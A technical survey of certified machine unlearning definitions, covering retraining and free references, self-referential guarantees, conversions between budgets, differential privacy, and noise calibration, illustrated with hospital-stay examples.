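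Radić and colleagues prove a related limit for certificates. Suppose a learner classifies a blood-test result as positive if it is at or above the lowest positive example in the training data. Two datasets share the lowest positive example, at 3, but the next lowest is 5 in one and 50 in the other. If someone deletes the example at 3, retraining gives a threshold of 5 for the first dataset and 50 for the second. An unlearner that receives only the trained model and the deleted example has the same input in both cases, so its output has the same distribution, which cannot be close to both retrained models. If N datasets give the unlearner the same input and their retrained models are far enough apart, ε, measured here by Rényi divergence, must be at least roughly log N.

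A developer can avoid this by storing more information during training. For threshold learners, the information needed to prepare for deleting up to m records grows at least in proportion to m, whereas the ordinary learner stores a single boundary point.

The free reference does not solve the problem in this example. The unlearner has access only to the deleted boundary point, and its output must be nearly the same whichever boundary point was deleted. It therefore has to return almost the same threshold for every dataset. It can be certified, but its model will be useless for most data.

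### Retraining can expose the people who stay

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) objects that perfect retraining can reveal data about people who never asked for deletion. Suppose five patients stayed in hospital for 2, 4, 5, 8 and 9 days, and the hospital publishes the median, taking the lower of the two middle values when the number of patients is even. The median is 5. If the patient who stayed 9 days has her record deleted, perfect retraining gives a median of 4. She then learns another patient's exact length of stay, which she could not have learned without requesting the deletion.

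Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact median is a poor choice for privacy even without deletions. They therefore construct a counting task that a differentially private algorithm can safely solve once. An attacker controls some of the records and deletes them in a planned order, so that each retrained result gives an answer about other people's data. With enough answers, the attacker can reconstruct almost the entire dataset. The number of records the attacker needs can grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the dataset.

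This attack affects the free reference as much as the retraining reference, because perfect retraining satisfies both. It also affects definitions that compare the unlearner with itself, since the output of retraining does not depend on the forget set. None of these definitions requires protection for the retained data, so the attack does not make their certificates false. But a developer who wants to protect the remaining patients needs a second guarantee. Chourasia and Shah recommend differential privacy for the retained records. Cohen and colleagues propose that deletions should reveal nothing about the remaining data beyond what the original model and the deleted records already reveal.

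Their survey also contains an argument in favour of retraining. The earlier definitions that perfect retraining fails to meet are so strict that they rule out some ordinary services. One of them, by Garg and colleagues, requires that what everyone else sees, even before the deletion, be almost the same as if the person deleting their data had never taken part. A bulletin board where people post messages and later remove them can't meet this requirement, because other users may already have read the messages.

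### What defenders of retraining claim for it

Two position papers from 2026 keep retraining as the baseline but limit what they claim for it. *Position* separates the definition of unlearning from whether a developer can afford to retrain. If retraining a large language model is too expensive, researchers can use a stated substitute as the baseline, such as the last checkpoint before the forget set entered training, or a smaller model they can retrain. They should not redefine unlearning as whatever is easier to measure.

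Its best example involves a model trained without permission on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems. The developer could make the model refuse those particular problems, and it would then pass a test of whether it had forgotten them. But the model might still be better at mathematics because of the solutions. A model retrained without them shows how much of that ability would exist anyway. The unlearned model should be able to solve the classes of problems that the retrained model can solve, and no others. The free reference also requires the influence of the solutions to be removed, but it does not require the unlearner to preserve abilities that the retained data support.

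*Position* also considers the complaint that retrained models do not always behave as people want. A retrained model may still answer questions about a deleted document because other documents contain the same facts, or it may invent an answer because it lacks the evidence. The paper accepts both as consistent with unlearning. Keeping a model from discussing a subject is a separate goal that requires a rule about its behaviour.

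Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, distinguish two goals that require different retrained reference models. They use "untraining" for removing the influence of specific examples, which is what the standard definition covers. They use "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour when the forget set contains only some examples of it. The reference for unlearning is a model retrained without any examples of the concept or behaviour, including those outside the forget set.

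The two goals can require opposite actions. If a forget set contains a few typical pictures of circles and the retained data contain thousands more, retraining without the forget set hardly changes the model. Leaving the model unchanged is then nearly perfect untraining, but it does not remove the concept of a circle. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and colleagues in which methods designed for untraining failed badly when the developer had found only some of the corrupted records in a dataset.

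Neither form of reference unlearning guarantees that the concept is removed, because both allow the reference to use every circle in the retained data. Retraining without any circles would set the right target, but a developer can rarely list every example of a concept. A model may learn a general ability, such as detecting edges in images, from many different kinds of example, so there may be no natural set of examples to leave out.

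## Comparing the unlearner with itself

Self-referential definitions require the same unlearner to produce indistinguishable outputs in two scenarios with the same retained data but different deleted data. In the empty-request form, the data in one scenario never included the forget set, so the unlearner has nothing to delete. In the two-forget-set form, each scenario includes a different forget set, which the unlearner deletes.

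### The two formulas

Let T(D) be whatever the developer stored about the dataset D during training, apart from the model itself. An unlearner U satisfies the empty-request form for a learner A if, for every R and every F of at most m records,

U(A(R ∪ F), F, T(R ∪ F)) ≈ U(A(R), ∅, T(R)).

It satisfies the two-forget-set form if, for every R and every pair of forget sets F and F′,

U(A(R ∪ F), F, T(R ∪ F)) ≈ U(A(R ∪ F′), F′, T(R ∪ F′)).

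The empty-request form comes from *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021). The two-forget-set form is Definition 2 of Van Waerebeke and colleagues. They write only one inequality, but the other inequality follows because the first must also hold with F and F′ exchanged. They state the definition for distributions of data rather than lists of records, and the deleted share of the data is the same in both scenarios.

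Suppose a model predicts that every patient will stay in hospital for the average time in its training data. Ana stayed 2 days, Ben 4, Cara 6 and Dev 10, so the model predicts 5.5 days. When Dev asks for deletion, the unlearner receives three arguments: the trained model (5.5), the forget set (Dev's 10 days) and the stored information (the number of training records, 4). It computes (4 × 5.5 − 10)/3 = 4, which is exactly the average for Ana, Ben and Cara. If the fourth patient had been Eve, with a stay of 20 days, the model would have predicted 8, and deleting her would give (4 × 8 − 20)/3 = 4. If the data contain only Ana, Ben and Cara and the request is empty, the unlearner also returns 4. It therefore satisfies both forms with ε = δ = 0.

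Dev's record affects all three arguments, even the count, and the unlearner has to cancel its influence on each. More complicated models need more stored information. The algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues stores the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around the trained model. For a model with 10,000 parameters, the matrix has 100 million entries, regardless of the number of records. Sekhari and colleagues wanted T not to grow with the dataset, so that the developer would not have to keep the training data.

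The definition allows T to be anything, up to the entire dataset. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, warn that someone may steal this stored information. Neither formula addresses that risk, because both restrict only the model that U returns. T(R ∪ F) can stay on the developer's disk after the deletion without affecting the certificate, so the developer has to erase or update it separately.

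The unlearners that Van Waerebeke and colleagues study have no such store. The forget set can influence them only through the model they start from, which is the exact minimiser of the loss on all the data. (In their paper, T is the number of training steps.)

### Which scenarios are adjacent

The definition compares two scenarios, called adjacent, if their retained data R are identical and only their deleted data F differ. This is slightly less obvious in the original wording by Sekhari and colleagues, which uses a dataset and a subset to delete. Heinzler and colleagues rewrote the definition in terms of R and F to make it explicit that the retained data are fixed.

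The table lists pairs of scenarios for the hospital example. The last column shows whether differential privacy for the learner compares the two original training sets, if adding or removing one record counts as one step.

| Pair of scenarios | Empty-request form | Two-forget-set form | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete Dev; or Dev was never in the data and the request is empty | Yes | No | Yes |
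| Delete Dev; or Eve was there instead and the unlearner deletes her | Only indirectly | Yes | In two steps |
| Delete Dev; or delete Cara from the same four patients | No | No | Training sets identical |
| Delete Dev in both, but Cara stayed 6 days in one and 9 in the other | No | No | In two steps |
| Delete Dev; or retrain without Dev and publish the result as it is | No | No | Yes |

A good unlearner should return different models for the two scenarios in the third pair, even though both start from the same dataset, because deleting Dev leaves an average of 4 days and deleting Cara leaves 5.3.

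In the fourth pair, the average after Dev's deletion is 4 days in one scenario and 5 in the other, and neither form limits this difference, so even a perfect certificate leaves the retained patients open to the attack Cohen and colleagues describe. Heinzler and colleagues point out that even the amount of noise may depend on the retained data. Differential privacy does not generally allow this, because the noise level could reveal which dataset the developer used.

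Van Waerebeke and colleagues write that their definition differs from differential privacy only in protecting the forget set instead of the whole training set. The definitions also differ in timing, since differential privacy limits what the original model reveals, whereas both self-referential forms apply only after a deletion. Until Dev makes his deletion request, the hospital could publish a model that reproduces his record word for word and still hold a valid unlearning certificate.

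### Why compare the unlearner with itself

A person who asks for deletion wants the updated model not to depend on her data, and a self-referential guarantee addresses this directly. She cares little whether the model resembles one the developer would have got by retraining. Suppose an observer knows every retained record and every detail of the procedure, and knows that the deleted patient stayed either 10 days or 20. If the observer starts at even odds, a two-forget-set certificate with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 caps the observer's confidence in either answer at 52.5%.

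The other advantage of the self-referential definition is that nobody has to choose and justify a second algorithm. Van Waerebeke and colleagues give this as their reason for replacing reference unlearning. An unlearner also no longer fails because it matches retraining at a learning rate slightly different from the reference algorithm's.

Sekhari and colleagues had a more practical motive. If a definition compares the unlearner's output with the learner's output, the learner usually has to add noise, which makes the original model less accurate even if nobody ever requests a deletion. In the empty-request form, the unlearner runs on both sides of the comparison and can add the noise on both. The learner can then be deterministic, and the developer can publish the learner's accurate model until the first request arrives.

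Self-comparison is also convenient for testing. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* keeps the retained data fixed and randomly chooses which of several candidate batches to include in training and then delete. An auditor tries to guess which was chosen from the unlearned model, so the test needs no retrained models.

### An earlier comparison of two worlds

Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) compared a system with itself in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, a year before Sekhari and colleagues did. They call any organisation that stores personal data a data collector. In the real world, a user sends data to the collector and later asks it to delete them. In the ideal world, the same collector runs the same program, but this user sends nothing. The collector is deletion-compliant if its final memory, together with everything the rest of the world has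 seen, has almost the same distribution in both worlds.

The structure resembles that of the empty-request form, since the same procedure runs with and without the deleted data, but the collector's whole memory has to match in both runs. A database fails if it marks an entry as deleted but keeps it on disk, or if it leaves a revealing gap where the entry was. An unlearner that returns a clean model but leaves the old Hessian in storage would fail for the same reason.

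The requirement also covers what other people saw before the deletion, so the collector may never show one user's data to another. Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, object that this rules out many real systems in which information flows between users, and propose a definition of deletion without this privacy requirement. The self-referential definitions avoid the problem because they don't cover anything the developer published before the request.

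Garg and colleagues also define closeness more strictly. The largest difference in any event's probability between the two worlds must be negligible, which corresponds to ε = 0 with a tiny δ. They note that a system can meet this limit and still be useful, because the collector may use the data freely until the deletion request.

Finally, the empty-request form runs the unlearner with nothing to delete, whereas in the ideal world nobody runs it at all. This difference matters if the unlearner adds noise. Had Dev never been a patient, the hospital would have published the plain average of 4 days. If it publishes 4.03 after deleting his record, an observer who knows the other three stays can tell that somebody requested a deletion, though the certificate still limits what she can learn about that person's record. The hospital could prevent this by passing every model through the noisy unlearner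 from the start, but it would then lose the accuracy that Sekhari and colleagues wanted to preserve.

Garg and colleagues also sketch a weaker variant, close to the two-forget-set form, that replaces the silent user with one who sends the same kinds of messages with different contents. The collector may then remember that it deleted something, but not what. The two-forget-set and empty-request forms give different results for the learner of Lu and colleagues, which trains on a small random sample of the data. How much of the sample remains after a deletion depends on how many patients left, not on who they were, so the two-forget-set form holds exactly for forget sets of equal size. The empty-request form fails if the model reveals how many examples it contains, because training on the retained data alone would have used a full sample.

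Both approaches also assume that the remaining data contain no trace of the deleted data. Garg and colleagues describe a user who registers under her real name and receives a pseudonym computed from it. She then opens a second account with the pseudonym as her name and asks the collector to delete only the first. The collector cannot know that the second account contains a trace of the first. Garg and colleagues exclude such cases by letting the deleting user send messages only to the collector and requiring her to delete everything she sent.

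In the unlearning definitions, holding R fixed has the same effect. Suppose Cara's record includes a doctor's note that compares her recovery with Dev's. The note appears in both scenarios, even the one in which Dev was never a patient. A certified model may therefore still reveal what the note says about him.

### Accuracy needs a separate condition

Neither form requires the model to be useful. A mechanism that returns the same untrained model for every request satisfies both with ε = δ = 0. It would fail under the retraining reference, so a developer who switches to self-comparison needs another way to check that the model is useful.

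Matching retraining does not guarantee accuracy on new data either. In a hospital version of an example from Sekhari and colleagues, a learner estimates how many patients return within a month. The true rate is 50%, and 500 of the 1,000 patients in the training data returned. If 200 of those who returned ask for deletion, perfect unlearning leaves 300 out of 800, an estimate of 37.5%. This is the same estimate that retraining without the deleted records would give, but it is less accurate than the original.

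For this reason Sekhari and colleagues define a deletion capacity alongside the privacy guarantee. It is the largest number of records that can be deleted while the expected loss on new data stays within 0.01 of the best possible, even if someone who can see the training data picks the most damaging requests. They prove that for some learning problems the capacity is below a fixed fraction of the dataset, even if the unlearner can read all the retained records.

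For convex losses, their algorithm can delete on the order of n/d^(1/4) of n records, where d is the number of parameters. Huang and Canonne proved that an unlearner without stored information cannot, in general, delete more than about n/d^(1/2). With 10,000 parameters and ignoring constants, the stored Hessian allows about ten times as many deletions.

Van Waerebeke and colleagues also treat accuracy separately. They set a target for the loss on the retained data and count how many training steps the unlearner needs to reach it.

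### How much of the reference remains

The right-hand side of the empty-request formula uses only the retained data, so it qualifies as a free reference:

Ā(R) = U(A(R), ∅, T(R)).

If T stores the whole dataset, this is the certifying algorithm that Koloskova and colleagues use for noisy fine-tuning. They present their result as reference unlearning, but their proof also establishes the empty-request form.

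The developer still chooses the reference by deciding what the unlearner does with an empty request, although the formula seems to leave no choice. If T stores the whole dataset, this decision can be completely arbitrary. Suppose a developer has proved a free-reference guarantee with some peculiar Ā. If the developer then makes the unlearner run Ā on the stored data whenever the request is empty, the empty-request form holds with the same budget. This changes nothing in practice, since nobody sends empty requests. A small T gives the developer less freedom, because the reference can use only the retrained model and a few statistics.

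Radić and colleagues close this gap by requiring that an unlearner return a model close to the one it received when there is nothing to delete. Huang and Canonne make a stricter assumption, called laziness, for some of their results. A lazy unlearner returns the model unchanged when the request is empty, so the right-hand side becomes A(R). The empty-request form then becomes the retraining reference and has the same problem with deterministic learners.

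Huang and Canonne say that the algorithms of Sekhari and colleagues are lazy. This is true of the one based on differential privacy, which returns the model unchanged for every request. It cannot be true of their main algorithm if its certificate is to hold:

1. The learner finds the parameters ŵ that minimise the average loss on all the data, and stores the Hessian at that point.
2. After a request, the unlearner subtracts the deleted records' share from the Hessian. It then takes one Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate where the new minimum lies.
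3. For strongly convex losses that are smooth enough, this lands within a distance proportional to (m/n)² of ŵ′, the true minimiser on the retained data. The unlearner then adds Gaussian noise.
4. With an empty request, the unlearner starts at ŵ′, the Newton step has length zero, and the unlearner adds the same Gaussian noise.

In the proof, the noise hides the small distance between the two centres. Without noise in the last step, the right-hand side would be a single point and the certificate would fail. The published pseudocode is easy to misread because its noise level grows with the number of deleted records, so a literal implementation adds no noise when the request is empty. The developer has to set the noise for the largest permitted request and use that level for every request.

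The reference in this algorithm is therefore the retrained model plus noise. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same definition for developers who no longer have the training data and must estimate the Hessian from similar data. The paper describes the goal as making the updated model indistinguishable from a retrained one, and it sets the noise by bounding the distance to the retrained model. This description omits the noise added to the retrained model but is otherwise a fair account of such proofs.

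The two-forget-set formula has no explicit reference, but fixing any F′ gives one. For example, F′ can contain just the record of an invented patient such as Eve. Anyone who has the retained data can add her record, train the model and then delete the record, without using Dev's data. Van Waerebeke and colleagues use this construction to prove that their form implies reference unlearning. Their form differs in requiring the unlearner's output to be close to every such reference at once.

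One of these references involves retraining. Definition 2 allows the forgotten data to have any distribution, including that of the retained data. When the two match, the full data also has that distribution, so the exact minimiser from which the unlearner starts is also the minimiser for the retained data. Every certified deletion must therefore be indistinguishable from the result of applying the unlearner to a perfectly retrained model, a comparison that is explicit in the empty-request form.

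## Converting one guarantee into the other

A proof for one definition often gives a guarantee under another, sometimes with a larger budget. Each row of the table starts from a guarantee with budget (ε, δ) and lists what follows for the same learner and unlearner. "Same" means the budget stays (ε, δ), and "doubled" means it becomes (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ). A lazy unlearner returns the model unchanged when the request is empty.

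| Starting guarantee | Retraining reference | Free reference | Empty-request form | Two-forget-set form | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining reference | – | Same | Same if lazy, otherwise doubled | Doubled | No |
| Free reference | Doubled if lazy, otherwise no | – | Doubled | Doubled | No |
| Empty-request form | Same if lazy, otherwise no | Same | – | Doubled | No |
| Two-forget-set form | Same if lazy and F′ may be empty, otherwise no | Same | Same if F′ may be empty, otherwise no | – | No |
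| Differential privacy of the learner | Same | Same | Same | Doubled | – |

The two reference rows assume that the certificate also covers an empty forget set. The last row assumes that neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one record, that the forget set holds one record, and that the unlearner does nothing.

### From self-comparison to a reference

Both self-referential forms give a free reference at no extra cost. The empty-request formula already contains one on its right-hand side. For the two-forget-set form, the proof is the first half of Lemma 3.1 by Van Waerebeke and colleagues:

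1. Before anyone names F, choose a stand-in forget set F₀, such as the record of an invented patient.
2. Define Ā(R) = U(A(R ∪ F₀), F₀, T(R ∪ F₀)). The only input is R, because whoever runs this procedure can supply F₀.
3. Apply the two-forget-set guarantee to F and F₀. The unlearner's output after deleting F is then (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from Ā(R), for every R and every F.

The stand-in must be a forget set that the original guarantee covers. If that guarantee compares only forget sets of equal size, F₀ must have as many records as F, and each size needs its own Ā. Van Waerebeke and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the deleted share of the data in advance. The problem does arise for the learner of Lu and colleagues, which trains on a small random sample.

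A second complication is that the lemma's proof uses a reference outside the class of learners in Van Waerebeke and colleagues' definition of reference unlearning. Learners in that class all start training with every parameter at zero, but the proof uses the unlearner itself as the reference, and the unlearner starts from the exact minimiser of the loss on the retained data and the stand-in together.

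This matters when the unlearner takes few steps. In the trivial regime, the unlearner only adds noise to the trained model and computes no gradients. A learner that starts from zero and also computes no gradients has learned nothing about the retained data, so its output has the same distribution for every dataset. It cannot match an unlearner whose output is centred near a different optimum for each dataset. The first half of the lemma is therefore false when the forget set is a small share of the data and the reference must take as many steps as the unlearner.

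The lemma's title, "Equivalence of definitions", is justified only if the reference may be any algorithm that takes just the retained data as input. Such an algorithm can add the stand-in records, find the minimiser and run the unlearner from that point. The paper's results on computing time use the two-forget-set definition directly, so they do not depend on the equivalence.

### From a reference to two forget sets

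The second half of the lemma goes the other way. Suppose Ā certifies the unlearner with budget (ε, δ). Write P for the unlearner's output after deleting F, P′ for its output after deleting F′, and Q for the distribution of Ā(R), which is the same in both cases. For every set S of outcomes,

P(S) ≤ e^ε · Q(S) + δ

≤ e^ε · (e^ε · P′(S) + δ) + δ

= e^(2ε) · P′(S) + (1 + e^ε)δ.

Exchanging F and F′ gives the other inequality. The result appears as "Reference Unlearning" in the last line of the published proof, but the proof establishes the two-forget-set form.

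A reference guarantee with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 converts to a two-forget-set budget of (2, 0.000037). Under the reference guarantee, an observer who starts at even odds can become at most about 73% confident that a model came from the unlearner and not the reference. If she is trying to tell which of two patients the developer deleted, she can become at most about 88% confident. To get a two-forget-set budget of (1, 0.00001) through this conversion, a developer has to prove the reference guarantee with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.0000038.

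The same argument proves the other doubled entries. A free-reference certificate that covers an empty request makes both U(A(R ∪ F), F, T(R ∪ F)) and U(A(R), ∅, T(R)) close to Ā(R), which gives the empty-request form. Under the empty-request form, the outputs for any two forget sets are both close to U(A(R), ∅, T(R)), so they are close to each other. If the two comparisons have budgets (ε₁, δ₁) and (ε₂, δ₂), the combined budget is ε = ε₁ + ε₂ and δ = max(δ₁ + e^(ε₁)δ₂, δ₂ + e^(ε₂)δ₁).

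The argument needs a shared intermediate distribution, so it fails if each forget set has its own reference. Heinzler and colleagues describe work by Benarroch and colleagues in which both the budget and the reference procedure may depend on the forget set. Such a certificate cannot be converted this way, however small its ε.

Converting a guarantee to the other definition and back also loses information. A two-forget-set guarantee with budget (ε, δ) gives a free reference with the same budget, but converting that back gives (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ), even though the original guarantee still holds. Recording which definition the proof established first is therefore useful.

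### Both increases can be tight

The doubling of ε is not just a product of a crude proof. Suppose an unlearner can return one of three models, with the following probabilities for one fixed set of retained patients:

| Model | Reference | After deleting Dev | After deleting Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every probability in the last two columns is between half and twice the reference probability. The unlearner therefore meets the free reference on these data with ε = ln 2 and δ = 0. But the first model is four times as likely after Dev's deletion as after Eve's, so the two-forget-set form needs ε = ln 4, which is twice as large. The same construction works for any ε if the reference gives the first two models small enough probabilities.

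The increase in δ can also be tight. With ε = 1, suppose one particular model reveals Dev's record. It appears with probability 0.000037 after his deletion, with probability 0.00001 under the reference, and never after Eve's deletion. Each comparison with the reference meets the budget (1, 0.00001). When the two deletions are compared directly, δ has to be at least 0.000037 whatever the value of ε, because ε only multiplies the model's probability after Eve's deletion, which is zero.

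Gaussian noise, which most certified methods use, comes close to this worst case. Suppose the reference adds Gaussian noise to a central model, and the two deletions shift the centre by equal distances in opposite directions. If the noise is just large enough for a reference budget of (1, 0.00001), the exact δ between the two deletions at ε = 2 is about 0.000032. The general conversion gives 0.000037, so calculating δ exactly would tighten the bound only slightly.

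If the deletions shift the centre in the same direction, the outputs may be closer to each other than to the reference. The factor of two is a worst case over unlearners, and proving the two-forget-set form directly may give a smaller budget. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* uses the factor to turn a measured difference between forget sets into a bound on the reference ε, but only for δ = 0, because the extra δ can make the converted bound useless.

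### No general route back to retraining

Neither self-referential form implies that the unlearned model resembles a retrained one. The fixed model that ignores its input shows this, and so can unlearners that look useful. Suppose an unlearner computes the correct average stay for the retained patients and then always adds one day, even when the request is empty. Its output depends only on the retained data, so it satisfies both self-referential forms and the free reference with ε = δ = 0. Retraining gives 4 days for Ana, Ben and Cara, while this unlearner always gives 5, so it fails under the retraining reference for every ε unless δ is 1.

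If the unlearner is lazy, the empty-request form becomes the retraining reference with the same budget, which rules out this example. A free-reference certificate also becomes a retraining certificate, but with twice the budget, because the proof has to compare both the unlearned and the retrained model with the output of Ā. Converting the two-forget-set form also requires that F′ may be empty, because otherwise the definition doesn't constrain the unlearner's output on an empty request.

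Sekhari and colleagues call their empty-request definition more general than a comparison with retraining. This is right if the developer may choose how the unlearner handles an empty request. A developer with a retraining certificate can make the unlearner return its input model when the request is empty, and the empty-request definition then holds with the original budget. If the unlearner does something else, the retraining certificate still guarantees that its output for an empty request is close to A(R), and by the chain argument the definition holds with double the budget.

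The closeness requirement of Radić and colleagues is weaker than laziness but still limits the distance from retraining. It caps at Γ(r) the probability that an empty request moves the model further than r. For a deterministic learner, let S be the set of models further than r from the retrained model. The empty-request guarantee then gives

P(U(A(R ∪ F), F, T(R ∪ F)) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Γ(r) + δ.

They show that if an empty request adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of d parameters, Γ(r) can be exp(−(r − σ√d)²/(2σ²)) for r of at least σ√d. With 10,000 parameters and σ = 0.01, σ√d is 1 and Γ(1.04) is about 0.0003. For a budget of (1, 0.00001), the unlearned model is therefore more than 1.04 from the retrained one in fewer than one in a thousand runs. This limits the numerical distance between the models but does not certify that the unlearned model is indistinguishable from a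 retrained one. It may be enough for a developer who needs to know that the model is still useful.

### Differential privacy without an update

If the learner is differentially private, the unlearner can return the trained model unchanged. It then outputs A(R ∪ F) after deleting Dev's record, and A(R) when given an empty request after training on R. The two datasets differ in one record, so differential privacy gives the empty-request guarantee with the same budget. Because this unlearner is lazy, the guarantee relative to retraining also follows. Guo and colleagues describe this approach for a single record, and Huang and Canonne use it in the empty-request form for larger forget sets.

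For the two-forget-set form, the developer has to compare R ∪ F with R ∪ F′. Removing Dev and then adding Eve takes two steps, so the budget doubles. Under the convention that neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record, the swap takes one step and the budget stays the same.

The replacement convention has a disadvantage because it compares only datasets of equal size. A learner that publishes the number of patients in its training data satisfies it with ε = δ = 0, but the number changes from four to three when Dev is missing. With no update, this learner fails both the retraining reference and the empty-request form, but it satisfies the free reference for one deletion at a time, since Ā can add one invented patient before training. Huang and Canonne define neighbours as datasets of the same size that differ in one entry, but their proof removes records, which requires the other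 convention. Anyone who uses this route should check which convention the learner's privacy proof covers.

Several deletions need group privacy, which extends a guarantee for one record to k records by removing them one at a time. Each step multiplies the earlier bound by e^ε and adds δ, so the budget after k steps is

(kε, δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)).

The growth in δ can matter more than the growth in ε. Huang and Canonne avoid much of the growth in δ by using concentrated differential privacy, which bounds the Rényi divergence of every order q by ρq. For k records, ρ becomes k²ρ, and converting to (ε, δ) once at the end gives ε = k²ρ + 2k√(ρ ln(1/δ)). The table compares the two calculations for a learner with ρ = 0.00018, which corresponds to ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.000001 for one record.

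| Records deleted | One step at a time | Concentrated version, with δ kept at 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ε = 1, δ = 0.000016 | ε = 1.02 |
| 50 | ε = 5, δ = 0.0014 | ε = 5.4 |
| 100 | ε = 10, δ = 0.21 | ε = 11.8 |

For 100 records, the step-by-step budget allows the guarantee to fail completely in about one case in five. The concentrated version has a slightly larger ε and a negligible δ, but it requires a value of ρ from the learner's privacy proof. Neither calculation shows that 100 deletions are safe at this noise level.

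The step-by-step formula also applies when a lazy unlearner handles k separate requests without stored information. Huang and Canonne prove this for disjoint forget sets whose total size is within the permitted number of deletions. After the first request, the model is close to U(A(D ∖ F₁), ∅), which equals A(D ∖ F₁) because the unlearner is lazy. The second request can therefore start from an ordinary trained model. Without laziness, it would start from a model to which the original guarantee might not apply. The proof assumes the requests are fixed in advance, so it does not cover people who choose their deletions after seeing a published model.

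Heinzler and colleagues point out that a developer who leaves the model alone never releases a second version, so nobody can recover deleted data by comparing versions. However, the learner has already given up accuracy to be private. Huang and Canonne describe unlearning as a bonus for developers who have already accepted this loss, and do not recommend accepting it for unlearning alone.

### Why unlearning does not give differential privacy

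The average length of stay shows that the converse fails. The unlearner that subtracts Dev's stay and divides again satisfies every unlearning definition in the table with ε = δ = 0. But the learner publishes an exact average, which changes from 4 to 5.5 days when Dev joins the other three patients. No finite ε covers this change unless δ is 1. Guo and colleagues give the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training records and answers by finding the most similar one. Deleting a record is exact unlearning, but the classifier exposes every record that remains.

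A converse does hold for unlearners whose output depends only on the trained model and not on the forget set, a case Sekhari and colleagues consider. The empty-request formula then compares U(A(R ∪ F)) with U(A(R)), so the output of training followed by unlearning barely changes when up to m records are removed. This is differential privacy for groups of m records. It applies to the combined procedure and not to the learner alone, which may still be deterministic.

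Huang and Canonne claim a broader limit. For convex losses that change at a bounded rate, they claim that no unlearner without stored information can delete more records than the approach based on differential privacy allows, which is about εαn/√(d log(1/δ)) of n records, where α is the permitted loss of accuracy. Van Waerebeke et al. and Heinzler et al. both cite the result in this broad form. However, the proof bounds the accuracy of differentially private procedures and then applies that bound to unlearners without stored information. This step is valid if the unlearner ignores the forget set, but Huang and Canonne's definition lets the unlearner read it.

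The difference matters for their own example loss. Each record is a unit vector, and the best model is the unit vector in the direction of the average record. Suppose a learner shortens this vector to length 1 − 0.001r, where r is the length of the average record. The loss rises by at most 0.001, and the unlearner can now recover the average record from the model. Since the definition fixes the number of records, the unlearner can subtract the deleted ones and return exactly the model that the learner would have produced from the retained data. It needs no stored information, has ε = δ = 0, and can delete a share of the data that does not shrink as d grows.

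The limit therefore holds for unlearners that ignore the forget set, which is how Sekhari and colleagues stated their earlier version. Radić and colleagues point out that no such limit can apply to every learner, because a learner could encode its whole training set in the model. For unlearners that read the forget set, whether the limit holds depends on how much the trained model itself reveals about the retained data, even if the developer stores nothing else.

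## Setting the noise and estimating the cost

An unlearner that relies on noise must add enough to hide the forget set's effect on the model. The definition determines how large a difference the noise has to hide. More noise makes the model less accurate. Further training can restore the accuracy, but uses some of the computation that unlearning was meant to save.

### Noise for a published mean

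Suppose a developer has published the mean of 1,000 values between 0 and 1, and ten people then ask to have their values deleted. The 990 retained values have a mean of 0.5. The unlearner only adds Gaussian noise to the old mean, with a budget of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

If the ten deleted values have mean a, the old mean is (990 × 0.5 + 10a)/1,000, or 0.495 + 0.01a. This is at most 0.005 from the retained mean of 0.5. But the old means for two different forget sets can differ by 0.01, because the old mean is 0.495 when a = 0 and 0.505 when a = 1.

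The standard formula for the noise that hides a difference of Δ is

σ = κΔ, with κ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε.

For this budget, κ is 4.84. If the reference is the retained mean plus the same noise, the unlearner needs noise with a standard deviation of about 0.024. Under the two-forget-set form, it needs 0.048. The formula slightly overestimates the noise required. An exact calculation gives 0.019 and 0.037, so the second figure is still about twice the first.

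The comparison depends on the retained data. If the retained mean is 0.9, the old mean lies between 0.891 and 0.901, so the two can differ by up to 0.009. The table gives the standard deviation in each case, assuming the unlearner also just adds noise when the request is empty.

| Guarantee | Retained mean 0.5 | Retained mean 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Free reference | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Empty-request form | 0.024 | 0.044 |
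| Two-forget-set form | 0.048 | 0.048 |

The free reference needs the least noise because Ā can add its noise to the midpoint of the possible range, 0.896, rather than to the retained mean. No amount of noise would satisfy the retraining reference here, because a plain mean is deterministic.

All of these amounts are large for a dataset of this size. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean of 990 of them has a sampling error of only about 0.009.

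### Retain sensitivity

In the empty-request row, the noise depends on the retained data. Heinzler and colleagues turn this into a general method. Let f be whatever the unlearner publishes before adding noise. Its retain sensitivity at R is

RS(R) = max ‖f(R ∪ Z) − f(R)‖,

where the maximum is over all sets Z of at most m records. For the mean, this is 0.01 times the retained mean or 0.01 times one minus the retained mean, whichever is larger. Global sensitivity, the usual quantity in differential privacy, also takes the maximum over R, which gives 0.01 for every dataset of this size. If the unlearner updates the model before adding noise, the definition compares its noiseless output after deleting Z with its noiseless output for an empty request.

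Their sufficiency theorem says that Gaussian noise with σ = κ · RS(R) gives the empty-request guarantee for ε and δ below one. The unlearner must have the whole dataset. The proof is short:

1. After a real request, the unlearner removes F from the dataset and obtains R. With an empty request, it has R already.
2. It therefore computes the same σ in both cases, so the two outputs are Gaussians of equal width.
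3. Their centres are at most RS(R) apart, because F is one of the sets Z in the maximum. The standard formula then applies.

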